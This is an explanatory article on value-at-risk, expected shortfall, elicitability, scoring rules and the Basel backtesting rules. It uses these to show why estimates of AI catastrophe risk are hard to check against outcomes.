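# Elicitability, backtesting and the unverifiability of tail risk estimates for AI catastrophe

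## Value-at-risk, expected shortfall and what it means to check a forecast

Tail risk is the risk of rare and very large losses. Banks and insurers estimate it to decide how much money to hold in reserve, and they mostly summarise it with one of two numbers. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that only a small stated share of outcomes, such as 1%, exceeds. Expected shortfall (ES), also known as conditional value-at-risk, is the average loss over the worst stated share of outcomes. Both numbers can describe any harm that has a size, including deaths, so they can also summarise estimates of how bad a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) might be.

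An estimate of tail risk is a forecast, and people who rely on forecasts want to check them. Bank supervisors do so by backtesting, which compares past risk forecasts with the losses that followed. VaR is elicitable, meaning that there is a penalty formula under which the true value is the unique best forecast on average. ES lacks this property, which set off a long argument over whether anyone could backtest it at all. Estimates of AI catastrophe risk are even harder to check because outcome data are rare or absent, and after human extinction nobody would be left to collect them.

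### Two summaries of a loss distribution

A loss distribution states how large a loss could be and how probable each size is. It can be a smooth curve, as for a portfolio of shares, or a short list of cases. Write L for the loss, counted as a positive number, and α for the confidence level, so that a 99% measure has α = 0.99 and concerns the worst 1% of outcomes. Then

VaR(α) = the smallest number ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ α.

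VaR is thus a quantile of the loss distribution. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, obtain ES by averaging VaR over every level from α upwards:

ES(α) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from α to 1.

*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) describes VaR as the minimum loss in the worst 1% of cases and ES as the expected loss in those cases.

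An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose yearly deaths from some hazard follow the distribution in the middle column below. The right-hand column is the same distribution with the probability of the last branch, roughly the death of everyone alive, moved to the branch above it.

| Deaths in the year | Probability | Probability with the last branch moved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
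| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 1 million | 0.0049 | 0.005 |
| 8 billion | 0.0001 | 0 |
| **99% VaR** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **99% ES** | 80,490,500 | 500,500 |

The 99% VaR is the smallest death toll at which the cumulative probability reaches 0.99. Zero deaths has probability 0.98, and adding the 1,000 branch brings the total to 0.995, so the VaR is 1,000 deaths. The ES is the average death toll over the worst 1% of probability. The 8 billion branch supplies 0.0001 of that 0.01, the 1 million branch supplies 0.0049, and the 1,000 branch supplies the remaining 0.005. Multiplying each probability by its death toll gives 800,000, 4,900 and 5, which sum to 804,905. Dividing by 0.01 gives an ES of about 80.5 million deaths.

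The answer depends on splitting the 1,000 branch. Averaging over every loss of at least 1,000 would cover the worst 2% of outcomes and give about 40 million, while averaging only over losses above 1,000 would cover the worst 0.5% and give about 161 million. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, showed that the competing definitions of ES mostly agree when the loss distribution is continuous but can disagree when single loss values have positive probability, as they do here. They chose the average over exactly the stated worst share of outcomes, which is the definition above.

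Moving the last branch leaves VaR unchanged and cuts ES by a factor of about 160. More than 99% of the original ES came from that branch, which had a probability of 1 in 10,000. VaR would reflect it only at a confidence level above 99.99%. In ordinary finance the two measures rarely differ this much. Nolde and Ziegel (2016) explain in *Elicitability and backtesting* that banking regulators chose a 97.5% level for ES because, under a normal distribution, it is close to the 99% VaR. In the example above, the 97.5% ES is about 32 million deaths, while the 99% VaR is 1,000 deaths.

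Besides not measuring how severe the worst losses are, VaR can understate total risk when hazards are assessed separately and their VaRs are added. Take two independent hazards, each with a 0.8% chance a year of killing 1 million people. Each has a 99% VaR of zero. Together they have about a 1.6% chance of killing at least 1 million, so their joint 99% VaR is 1 million. The ES of a sum, by contrast, never exceeds the sum of the separate ES figures. Acerbi and Tasche proved this for every loss distribution with a finite average loss, including lumpy ones, and it is one of the main reasons regulators moved from VaR to ES.

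### Scoring functions, proper scoring rules and elicitability

A scoring function takes a forecast x, a single number, and the outcome y, and returns a penalty. Squared error, (x − y)², is the most familiar. Suppose that a forecaster has to name one number for next year's deaths and will pay the squared error. The expected penalty works out as

expected (x − Y)² = variance of Y + (x − mean of Y)².

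The forecaster has no influence over the variance, and the other term vanishes only when x is the mean, so only the mean minimizes expected squared error. In the example the mean is 804,915 deaths a year, which is not the outcome in any branch. In 98 years out of 100, a forecast of zero gets a perfect score, while the mean gets a penalty of about 650 billion. The mean does better only on average over all the branches, and nearly all of its advantage comes from the branch with 8 billion deaths, after which nobody would be alive to score the forecasts.

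*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) gives the general definitions. A scoring function is strictly consistent for a feature of a distribution, such as its mean, if reporting the feature's true value gives a lower expected penalty than reporting any other number, for every distribution in the class under study. A feature is elicitable if it has a strictly consistent scoring function. The mean is elicitable because squared error is strictly consistent for it.

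Quantiles are elicitable too, so VaR is as well. The usual scoring function for a 99% VaR forecast gives a penalty of 0.01 for each unit the forecast is above the outcome and 0.99 for each unit it is below. If a forecast in the example is between 0 and 1,000 deaths, raising it by one increases the penalty by 0.01 with probability 0.98, when the outcome is zero, and reduces it by 0.99 with probability 0.02, when the outcome is higher. The expected reduction, 0.0198, is larger than the expected increase, 0.0098, so the forecaster should go higher. Above 1,000, the expected reduction falls to 0.99 × 0.005, or 0.00495, and the expected increase rises to 0.00995, so the forecaster should go lower. The best forecast is therefore 1,000, which is the VaR. This calculation depends on the probability that deaths exceed the forecast but not on how far they exceed it, so an expert could move the last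 branch anywhere above 1,000 without changing the best forecast.

Gneiting proved that no strictly consistent scoring function exists for expected shortfall (ES) alone, but *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) describes functions that score ES and value-at-risk as a pair.

Forecasters can also state a whole distribution, or the probability of an event, instead of a single summary. A scoring rule sets the penalty for such a forecast. The rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the distribution they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. He proposed (p − y)², where p is the stated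 probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The algebra is the same as for squared error and the mean, so someone who believes q but reports p adds (p − q)² to their expected penalty.

Any consistent scoring function yields a proper scoring rule, since one can reduce the stated distribution to, for example, its VaR and score that. But the resulting rule is usually not strictly proper. Suppose one forecaster states the distribution in the middle column of the table and another states the one in the right-hand column. VaR is elicitable, so a good score for it exists, but a rule built on the 99% VaR gives both forecasters the same penalty in every possible year, even though one thinks humanity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying out and the other thinks it has none.

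### Honest reports, better forecasts and correct forecasts

When people ask whether someone can check a risk estimate, they may have any of three questions in mind, and each needs different evidence.

One question is whether the forecaster has a reason to report what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat this as the role of scoring rules in elicitation, as opposed to evaluation. Answering it takes no record of past outcomes, because a proper rule is defined by the expected penalty under the forecaster's own beliefs, and a rule can be proved proper mathematically. But a proper rule gives the forecaster a reason to report their beliefs only if they expect that the outcome will arrive and that somebody will then apply the penalty. The reason can also be very weak for rare events. Someone who believes that an event has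 a probability of 1 in 10,000 and reports 1 in 100 raises their expected Brier penalty by less than 0.0001, on a scale where the worst penalty is 1.

Another question is which of two forecasters is better, and answering it requires outcomes. The usual method is to average each forecaster's penalties over the same set of occasions and prefer the lower average. For a single-number forecast, this works only if the quantity is elicitable and the scoring function matches the quantity the forecasters set out to give. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price by a statistician who knew the process and forecast its true mean each day, an optimist who always said 5, and a pessimist who always said 0.05. Under squared error the statistician had the lowest average penalty, 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. Under absolute error the pessimist came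 out slightly ahead, and under relative error the optimist did. Waghmare and Ziegel note that even proper scoring rules can disagree on how to rank two imperfect forecasters, however much data there is. A comparison also doesn't show whether the better forecaster is good.

A traditional backtest checks whether a given forecast is right. Its null hypothesis is that the forecasts are correct, and it looks for outcomes that would be improbable if that were true. This also requires outcome data, but it doesn't depend on elicitability, as Fissler and colleagues point out, so a bank's ES forecasts can be tested even though ES is not elicitable. Such a test can reject a forecast but cannot show that it is correct. Nolde and Ziegel add that the probability of catching a wrong model is practically impossible to control, because a model can be wrong in too many ways.

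Passing a backtest can be weak evidence that a forecasting method is good, even with plenty of data. In a simulation by Fissler and colleagues, the average return changed from day to day. One method used each day's average, while a cruder one used only the long-run distribution. Over 250 days, the traditional tests accepted the cruder method because its forecasts were correct given the little information it used.

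Forecasts of rare events are hard to check for the simpler reason that they need so many years of data. If the middle column of the table were a forecast for each year, with years independent, the chance of going 250 years without the 8 billion outcome would be about 97.5%. A test at the conventional 5% level could reject the 1 in 10,000 figure as too high only after roughly 30,000 years without that outcome.

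### What an expert states about an AI catastrophe

An expert who gives a probability p and a severity s for an AI catastrophe has stated a loss distribution with two outcomes, a loss of s with probability p and zero otherwise. If p is at most 1%, the 99% VaR is zero whatever the severity, and the 99% ES is 100 × p × s. A yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 and a severity of 8 billion deaths give an ES of 80 million deaths. A tenfold error in either input produces a tenfold error in the ES. If p is above 1%, both measures equal s and do not depend on p.

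This arithmetic assumes that "severity" means the average loss if the event happens, but experts may well mean something else. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who complained that surveys ask people for their best prediction without saying what "best" means, so some report a mean, some a median and some another quantile. These can differ enormously for a loss with a long tail. An expert who believes the middle column of the table and is asked "If at least a million people die, how many will?" could honestly answer 1 million, the median, or about 161 million, the mean. Combining the mean with the 0.5% probability of such an event gives the correct ES of 80.5 million, while using the median gives 500,000.

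The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, has each bank compare its one-day 99% VaR forecasts with its trading results over the previous 12 months. That gives about 250 forecasts, and the bank's accounts record the profit or loss for each one a day later. The committee kept the horizon at one day because a large bank changes its positions over several days, and it concluded that comparing longer-horizon forecasts with actual results "would probably not be a meaningful exercise".

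An estimate of AI catastrophe risk often covers decades, during which developers build different systems and governments pass laws, some of them in response to the estimate itself. The forecast period produces one outcome, compared with 250 daily outcomes in a typical value-at-risk backtest. If no catastrophe has happened by the end, the expert who said 1 in 1,000 gets a somewhat better score than the expert who said 1 in 20, but the outcome refutes neither figure. The severity estimate can't be scored in that case, because there is no loss to compare it with.

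## A bank's daily value-at-risk forecast, checked by counting

A bank supervisor is better placed than almost anyone to check a tail estimate, because a bank makes about 250 daily value-at-risk (VaR) forecasts a year and the outcome of each is known by the next evening.

### The quantile score

The usual score for a 99% VaR, with its penalties of 0.01 and 0.99 per unit, extends to any level α: the forecaster pays 1 − α for each unit the forecast x is above the loss y, and α for each unit it is below. If F(x) is the probability that the loss is at or below x, raising the forecast slightly changes the expected penalty, per unit, by

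(1 − α) × F(x) − α × (1 − F(x)) = F(x) − α.

This is negative below the α-quantile and positive above it, so the expected penalty is lowest at the VaR. Nolde and Ziegel note that the result still holds after applying any increasing function, such as the logarithm, to both x and y, so VaR has a family of valid scores.

An invented bank has normally distributed daily losses with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1 million. Its true 99% VaR is $2.33 million, and reporting that figure gives an average penalty of about $26,700 a day. Reporting the 98% quantile instead, $2.05 million, gives an average penalty of about $27,900. That is only about 5% higher, and the ranking in any one year depends on a handful of days. The lower forecast reduces the penalty by about $2,700 on each day when the loss is below $2.05 million and adds $270,000 on each day when the loss exceeds $2.33 million.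 In a year with no more than two losses above $2.05 million, which happens about one year in eight, the understated figure gets the lower total penalty.

### Green, amber and red

Bank supervisors count breaches, which are days when the loss exceeds the VaR forecast, instead of using this score. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in the version effective from January 2023, a bank compares each day's forecast with its actual profit or loss and with what it would have made or lost if it had kept the previous evening's positions unchanged. The bank counts breaches separately for each comparison, and the larger count applies. A day for which the bank cannot produce the figures also counts as a breach.

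A correct 99% VaR should have about 2.5 breaches in 250 days. Four or fewer breaches put the bank in a green zone, five to nine in an amber zone, and ten or more in a red zone. The count determines a multiplier on the bank's capital requirement. The multiplier is 1.50 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 through the amber zone, and is 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use its own model.

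If each forecast is correct given what was known the evening before, each day has a 1% chance of a breach regardless of what happened earlier, even though the bank's positions and the market change daily. Nolde and Ziegel point out that the number of breaches then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 250 tosses of a coin with a 1% chance of heads, under essentially no assumptions about the losses themselves. This holds only for forecasts one period ahead, because forecasts over several days have overlapping outcomes.

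The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* uses this distribution to set the zones. The amber zone starts at the smallest number of breaches for which a correct model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many or fewer, and the red zone starts where that chance reaches 99.99%. The guidance also tabulates how often incorrect models would produce each number of breaches, which gives the following chances over 250 days.

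| Share of days the "99%" VaR really covers | Expected breaches | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A bank whose breaches are twice as likely as they should be stays in the green zone about 44% of the time. The test's power, or chance of detecting that error, is therefore about 56%, even if the amber zone counts as detection. Lowering the green zone's limit from four breaches to three would catch more such banks, but it would also raise the share of accurate models that leave the green zone to about 24%.

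More data makes a misreported VaR easier to detect. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) cites calculations by the economist Paul Kupiec for a bank that reports its 97% VaR as its 99% VaR. A standard statistical test detects this about 65% of the time with one year of data and about 90% with two. The misreporting makes the bank's capital charge 20% too small if losses are normally distributed, and 27% too small under a fatter-tailed distribution that Campbell also considers.

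The multiplier is meant to make up for this, since supervisors chose the steps so that a bank with five breaches holds roughly the capital a correct model would have required. But it does so only for banks that the count catches. Suppose that capital is proportional to both the multiplier and the bank's own risk figure, and that losses are normally distributed. A bank that reports its 98% quantile then understates its risk by about 12%, while its average multiplier is only about 9% higher than an accurate bank's. It therefore holds about 4% less capital than if it had reported accurately. The Basel Committee conceded in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) that no such test could flag every bad model without also flagging many good ones. It adopted the count anyway because it considered an imperfect rule better than pure judgement or no incentive at all.

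### Breaches that are large or come together

The size of a breach has no effect on the count. A bank that exceeds its VaR three times by $1 stays in the green zone, and so does a bank that exceeds it three times by $1 billion. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (Gordy and McNeil, 2020) studies tests that account for how far into the tail a loss fell, by weighting each breach according to the probability the bank's model assigned to it. For these tests, the supervisor needs the model's forecasts for larger losses as well as the VaR figure.

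Timing has no effect on the count either. Campbell remarks that four breaches in a row may be a worse sign than eight spread evenly, although only the eight would raise the multiplier. Breaches tend to cluster when a model responds too slowly to a more turbulent market, and the bank then holds too little capital for as long as the turbulence lasts. In *Evaluating Interval Forecasts* (1998), Christoffersen criticised testing only the overall breach rate when the spread of outcomes varies over time. His Markov test compares how often a breach follows a breach with how often a breach follows a quiet day. If a bank's 99% VaR forecasts are right, both rates should be 1%. But in a typical year a correct model has only two or three breaches, so the test has very little data on what follows a breach.

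A newer method lets the supervisor act on a cluster of breaches without waiting for the end of the year. Ruodu Wang, a statistician at the University of Waterloo, and two co-authors treat backtesting as a series of bets against the bank's forecasts. In a simple version for VaR, the supervisor starts with an imaginary $1 and each day bets 1% of the current total that a breach will occur. A winning bet pays back 100 times the stake, so the total nearly doubles on a breach and shrinks by 1% on any other day. If the bank's VaR is correct or too high, the bets make no money on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, however often the supervisor checks it. Five breaches in the first five days would bring the total to about $31, while five spread over a full year would leave it at about $2.70.

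### The right count without any knowledge

A forecaster who knows nothing about markets can get the right number of breaches. For the invented bank above, the forecaster could report a VaR of $1 billion on 99 days, which no loss will exceed, and a VaR of minus $1 billion on the hundredth, which the day's result is sure to breach. (A negative VaR is a claim that the bank is almost sure to make at least that much profit.) Breaches will then occur on exactly 1% of days. A supervisor would notice numbers this absurd, but less extreme ones also work. A bank that loses money on half of its days could report a VaR of zero on one day in 50 and a very high figure on the rest, and it would have breaches on about 1% of days.

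In *CAViaR*, Engle and Manganelli use a version in which the forecaster picks the days with low forecasts at random. Breaches then occur at the correct rate and independently of each other, so the Markov test and similar tests cannot detect the trick. But anyone who sees the day's forecast knows almost for certain whether a breach will follow. Engle and Manganelli therefore proposed the dynamic quantile test, which checks whether breaches are related to earlier breaches or to the VaR forecast itself. A supervisor can run it with only the bank's past forecasts and results.

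They also applied the test to less contrived forecasts, fitting several VaR models to daily returns on General Motors, IBM and the S&P 500 from 1986 to 1999 and keeping the last 500 days for testing. One model, called adaptive, raises the VaR after every breach and lowers it very slightly after every other day. For the S&P 500, its 99% VaR was breached six times in the 500 test days, against an expected five, so a supervisor counting breaches would have found nothing wrong. But the dynamic quantile test rejected the adaptive model's 99% VaR at the 1% level for all three assets.

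The arithmetic of such a rule explains why it does so well on the count. Suppose the forecast goes up by $990,000 after a breach and down by $10,000 after any other day. Over 250 days, its total change is

$1 million × (number of breaches − 2.5).

If the forecast ends the year within $1 million of where it started, there must have been two or three breaches, whatever the market did. The rule keeps the count near its target by correcting for past errors, without using any information about what the bank owns.

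### Uninformed experts and the tests they can pass

Forecasters who state probabilities can exploit tests in a similar way. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance, and likewise for every other probability they state. *Asymptotic Calibration*, by Foster and Vohra, treats forecasting as a game in which an opponent called Nature picks the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can make it rain whenever the stated chance is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, and the forecasts will be badly calibrated. Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows no meteorology can avoid this by choosing each day's number at random in a particular way, which almost guarantees good calibration in the long run for every possible sequence of weather.

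In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni extended the result from calibration to any test on a record of fixed length, provided that a forecaster who states the true probabilities passes at least 95% of the time. If the weather were drawn from a lottery the forecaster knew, the forecaster could announce that lottery's probabilities and pass at least 95% of the time. Because this holds for every possible lottery, the minimax theorem of game theory implies that a single randomised strategy passes at least 95% of the time against every sequence of weather. A forecaster needs to know only how the test works to use that strategy. The same reasoning applies to VaR forecasts and to the dynamic quantile test, as long as the test rarely rejects correct forecasts.

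Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni showed in 2008 that there are tests ignorant forecasters cannot pass, but that these tests must use predictions about situations that have not yet arisen. For example, a forecaster would have to state in advance what they would predict for Friday if Thursday were wet and if it were dry. A supervisor who receives one number a day cannot run such a test.

Backtests are still useful for banks despite these theorems. A bank with a poor model is usually not choosing its forecasts optimally to pass the test, and ordinary errors lead to too many breaches. But the theorems show that a pass is weak evidence of knowledge if the forecaster had a reason to game the test.

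Comparing forecasters gets around much of the problem. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of weather that alternates strictly between rain and sun. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on rainy days and 0% on sunny days, and another gives 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their average Brier scores (the squared gap between forecast and outcome) are 0 and 0.25. The 0.25 alone would not reveal an uninformed forecaster, because nobody could expect to do better if the weather were like a fair coin. The other forecaster's score shows that more was knowable. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proved in 2008 that a simple test of this kind can identify which of two experts knows the true probabilities, provided that one of them does, but the test can still produce a winner when neither does.

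The quantile score deals with the billion-dollar trick in the same way. Each of the 99 high forecasts gets a penalty of about $10 million and the low one about $990 million, so the average penalty is $19.8 million a day, compared with $26,700 for forecasting the true VaR. Nolde and Ziegel suggest that supervisors score a bank's own model against a standard one and approve it only if it is significantly better. This puts the burden of proof on the bank, whereas under the usual count a bank passes unless the evidence against it is strong.

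### The same test with yearly outcomes

The binomial calculation depends on the number of forecasts, not on the length of time each one covers. If an AI developer published a 99% VaR for the yearly harm from its systems, starting with 2026, a supervisor would not have 250 outcomes until the end of 2275. Even then, a developer whose figures covered only 98% of years would have a 44% chance of being in the green zone.

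With 20 years of outcomes, a correct 99% VaR has an 82% chance of no breaches, and a VaR that covers only 95% of years has a 36% chance. One breach would not be enough to reject the forecasts at the usual 5% level, since a correct VaR has about an 18% chance of at least one. Two breaches would be enough, but a developer whose true breach rate was five times the claimed 1% would have two or more in 20 years only 26% of the time. Comparing two developers' scores would be difficult for the same reason, because each year would add only one score for each of them.

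## Expected shortfall, which cannot be scored on its own

A bank supervisor can check value-at-risk (VaR) by counting the days when losses exceed the forecast. Expected shortfall (ES) is harder to check because it is an average over the worst outcomes, and each day produces only one outcome, which is usually not among the worst. A scoring function cannot get around this difficulty, because none gives the true ES the lowest average penalty in the way the quantile score does for the true VaR. Three small distributions are enough to prove this.

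### Why no scoring function works

At confidence level α = 0.5, ES is the average loss over the worst half of outcomes. Distribution A is a certain loss of 1. Distribution B is a loss of 2 with probability 0.25 and no loss otherwise. The mixture draws from A or B with equal probability.

| | Probability of loss 0 | Probability of loss 1 | Probability of loss 2 | Average of the worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
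| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Equal mixture | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.25 |

The worst half of B has probability 0.25 at a loss of 2 and 0.25 at a loss of 0, so its average loss is 1. The worst half of the mixture has probability 0.125 at a loss of 2 and 0.375 at a loss of 1, so its average loss is 1.25.

Suppose some scoring function made the true ES the unique best forecast for every distribution. Under both A and B, a forecast of 1 would then have a lower expected penalty than a forecast of 1.25. Since a fair coin picks between A and B, the expected penalty under the mixture is the average of the expected penalties under A and B, so a forecast of 1 would also be better under the mixture. But the mixture's ES is 1.25, so 1.25 should have the lowest expected penalty. This is a contradiction, so no such scoring function exists.

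Any elicitable quantity that has the same value for two distributions must have that value for every mixture of them. VaR meets this condition. If two distributions each have a 1% chance of a loss above $2 million, every mixture of them also has a 1% chance. Variance does not meet it, because a guaranteed loss of 0 and a guaranteed loss of 2 both have zero variance, while their equal mixture has a variance of 1. The condition goes back to Kent Osband's 1985 doctoral thesis. Stefan Weber showed in 2006 that ES is not elicitable, and Gneiting's 2011 article on point forecasts brought the result to the attention of financial risk managers.

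ES changes under mixing because the cut-off for the worst outcomes changes. The 50% VaR is 1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for the mixture. The worst half of the mixture therefore contains three quarters of A's probability and one quarter of B's, instead of half of each.

The proof requires one scoring function to work for every distribution. Someone who assumes that losses are normal with mean zero can score ES, because the 97.5% ES is then always 2.34 times the standard deviation, and the average squared loss, which gives the standard deviation, is elicitable. But the score then depends on the assumed shape of the tail. For a heavier-tailed distribution with the same variance, the true ES could be 2.90 standard deviations, and the best forecast under this score would still be 2.34.

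### The dispute over backtesting

Many people in finance concluded that ES could not be backtested because it could not be scored. In March 2013 the trade magazine *Risk* ran the headline "Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant". That October the Basel Committee proposed that banks calculate their capital from ES but keep backtesting VaR, and critics took this as a sign that ES was flawed. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors later chose VaR for its global capital standard, partly because it saw no way to backtest ES.

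Acerbi and Szekely (2014), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, argued that ruling out ES backtests because ES is not elicitable confuses ranking several models, which needs elicitability, with testing one model, which does not. Supervisors have to test each bank's model separately because every bank holds a different portfolio. Their VaR backtests had never used elicitability, since they only count breaches. Variance isn't elicitable either, yet people have long tested variance forecasts. Statisticians had also published ES backtests before 2011, including one in 2004 by Kerkhof and Melenberg, who found it more powerful than the VaR test.

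Acerbi and Szekely offered three tests of their own. The easiest to apply uses 250 days of 97.5% forecasts and works as follows. Each evening the bank records its VaR and ES forecasts for the next day. If the next day's loss exceeds the VaR, the supervisor divides the loss by the ES forecast and keeps the result, and on all other days the supervisor records zero. After 250 days the supervisor calculates

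Z = 1 − (sum of the recorded ratios) / 6.25,

where 6.25 is the expected number of breaches, 250 × 0.025. If both forecasts are right, each day's ratio averages 0.025, so the sum averages 6.25 and Z averages zero. Negative values of Z suggest that the bank understates its risk. A value below −0.7 is a warning at the 5% level, and a value below −1.8, which a correct model would produce about once in 10,000 years, puts the bank in the red zone.

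The invented bank of the previous section has normally distributed daily losses with a standard deviation of $1 million, so its 97.5% VaR is $1.96 million and its ES is $2.34 million. The supervisor gets a warning when losses on breach days total more than about $24.9 million in the year. Six breaches of ordinary size would total about $14 million and leave Z near zero. If one of the six were a $14 million loss instead, Z would be about −0.76 and the supervisor would get a warning, even though the bank had almost exactly the expected number of breaches.

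To set the alarm levels, the supervisor simulates thousands of years from the bank's own forecast distributions, calculates Z for each and looks at how low it falls when the model is right. Acerbi and Szekely found that −0.7 and −1.8 fit a wide range of distributions, so a supervisor can use them without storing the bank's full forecasts. For very heavy tails, such as a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the right levels are about −0.8 and −4.4. A fixed level of −1.8 would then produce far more false red alarms, which Acerbi and Szekely thought was probably a good thing.

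Their other two tests are for different errors. One averages the ratio of loss to ES forecast over breach days only, so it doesn't measure how many breaches occur and is meant for use after the supervisor has tested the VaR. The other requires the bank's whole forecast distribution. It finds the percentile at which each loss fell and calculates the ES that those percentiles imply. The table below gives the chance that each test detects a bank whose model has nearly normal tails, at a false-alarm rate of about 4%.

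| What the model gets wrong | ES in the model | True ES | Count of 99% VaR breaches | Z test | Breach-size test | Percentile test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All losses are 13.7% larger | 2.37 | 2.70 | 39% | 47% | not applicable | 39% |
| Same variance, much heavier tail | 2.35 | 2.90 | 12% | 12% | not applicable | 49% |
| Same 97.5% VaR, much heavier tail | 2.37 | 3.84 | 34% | 39% | 92% | 80% |

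In the middle row, the model understates ES by about a fifth because it gets the shape of the tail wrong, and the breach count and the Z test each miss the error about seven times in eight. The test that detects it most often needs far more information from the bank than one or two numbers a day.

### A score for VaR and ES together

If a bank's own model fails a backtest that assesses one model at a time, the bank has to fall back on a standard method that the regulator prescribes. Fissler and colleagues pointed out that the standard method might fail the same test or be worse than the model it replaces. They proposed that supervisors compare the two directly, which requires a score.

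The score exists because ES becomes elicitable when the forecaster reports it together with VaR. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2015) gave the first general proof. Statisticians already knew that the variance, which is not elicitable alone, is elicitable together with the mean, because the pair can be converted to and from the averages of the loss and its square. Frongillo and Kash had conjectured that pairs without such a simple conversion could not be elicitable in general. Acerbi and Szekely had found a score for VaR and ES that worked if ES was less than a chosen multiple of VaR, and the general proof removed that condition.

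One such score is simple enough to verify by hand. Write v for the VaR forecast, e for the ES forecast and y for the loss. First define an adjusted loss,

C = v + (excess of y over v) / (1 − α),

where the excess is zero if y is below v. At the 97.5% level, C equals v on an ordinary day, and on a breach day it adds 40 times the amount by which the loss exceeded v.

Rockafellar and Uryasev proved in 2002 that the average of C is lowest when v is the true VaR, and that this lowest average is the true ES. The minimum is at the VaR because C is the quantile score divided by 1 − α, plus the loss itself, which the forecaster cannot affect. When v is the VaR, the average of C is the VaR plus the average excess over it in the worst 2.5% of outcomes, and that sum is the ES.

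The joint score is then

S = ln(e) + C / e,

which works whenever ES is positive. Whatever positive number the forecaster reports for e, the VaR forecast affects the expected score only through the average of C, so the true VaR is the best report. With the true VaR in place, the expected score is ln(e) + ES/e. Its slope is (e − ES)/e², which is negative when e is too low and positive when e is too high, so the true ES is the best report as well. The earlier proof does not rule this out, because the pairs of VaR and ES for A and B are (1, 1) and (0, 1). They are different pairs, so nothing requires their mixture to share a value with them.

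### Comparing a bank with a standard method

In a comparative backtest, the supervisor averages the joint score over the same days for the bank's model and for the standard method, then divides the difference by an estimate of its statistical error. Fissler and colleagues put the bank in a green zone if its model is significantly better than the standard, a red zone if it is significantly worse, and a yellow zone if the difference is not significant. A lenient supervisor passes banks in the green and yellow zones, while a strict one passes only those in the green zone. Fissler and colleagues compare the strict rule with drug licensing, where the most convincing evidence for a new medicine is a trial in which it beats the alternative.

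They also ran this test in the simulation described in the first section, treating the method that used each day's average return as the bank's and the cruder one as the standard. Over 10,000 samples of 250 days, the bank was in the green zone in 87% and in the yellow zone in the other 13%. But the two methods differed greatly in quality, because the daily average varied as much as the random noise around it, and smaller differences take more data to detect.

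Ranking two forecasters can take more data than rejecting one of them. Suppose one forecaster for the invented bank reports the true 97.5% VaR and ES, $1.96 million and $2.34 million, and another reports figures 20% lower, $1.57 million and $1.87 million. With amounts in millions, their expected joint scores are 1.85 and 2.00. The daily difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.75, more than ten times its average. A comparison at the 5% level would therefore need roughly 830 trading days, over three years, for an 80% chance of finding the second forecaster significantly worse. A count of breaches would usually reject the second forecaster within one year, because its VaR would be breached about 15 times when the supervisor expects six.

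VaR and ES also have many valid joint scores. These can rank imperfect forecasters differently, and Fissler and colleagues left open which one regulators should use.

### Conditional elicitability and backtestability

Emmer, Kratz and Tasche suggested scoring ES in two steps and called it conditionally elicitable. The forecaster first reports VaR, which the quantile score can assess. Once the VaR is fixed, ES is the average loss on days when the loss exceeds the VaR, at least if the distribution is continuous, so squared error can score it like any other mean. The mixture argument does not apply here because, when distributions share a VaR, the ES of their mixture is the weighted average of their ES figures, with the same weights.

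The second step relies on the first, so an error in the VaR forecast can distort the test of the ES forecast. Criticizing their own earlier tests, Acerbi and Szekely (2017) asked in *General properties of backtestable statistics* how anyone could know that a VaR forecast is exactly right, since a test can rule out only large errors. Suppose the invented bank's ES forecast is exactly right but its VaR forecast is 10% too low. Extra days then count as breaches, and the sum in the Z test comes out 44% too high on average, so the bank appears to have understated its ES. If the VaR forecast is 10% too high, the sum comes out a third too low, and a bank that does understate its ES can escape notice.

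The same paper strictly defines a quantity as backtestable if some function of the forecast and the outcome has an average that is zero exactly when the forecast is right and rises as the forecast rises. For the mean, this function can be the forecast minus the outcome. For VaR, the supervisor can record 1 on days when the loss is within the forecast and 0 on breach days, then subtract α. Every backtestable quantity is elicitable, so ES is not backtestable in this sense. In 2014 the two researchers wrote that elicitability had nothing to do with backtesting, but by 2017 they accepted that, strictly speaking, ES had rightly been considered non-backtestable.

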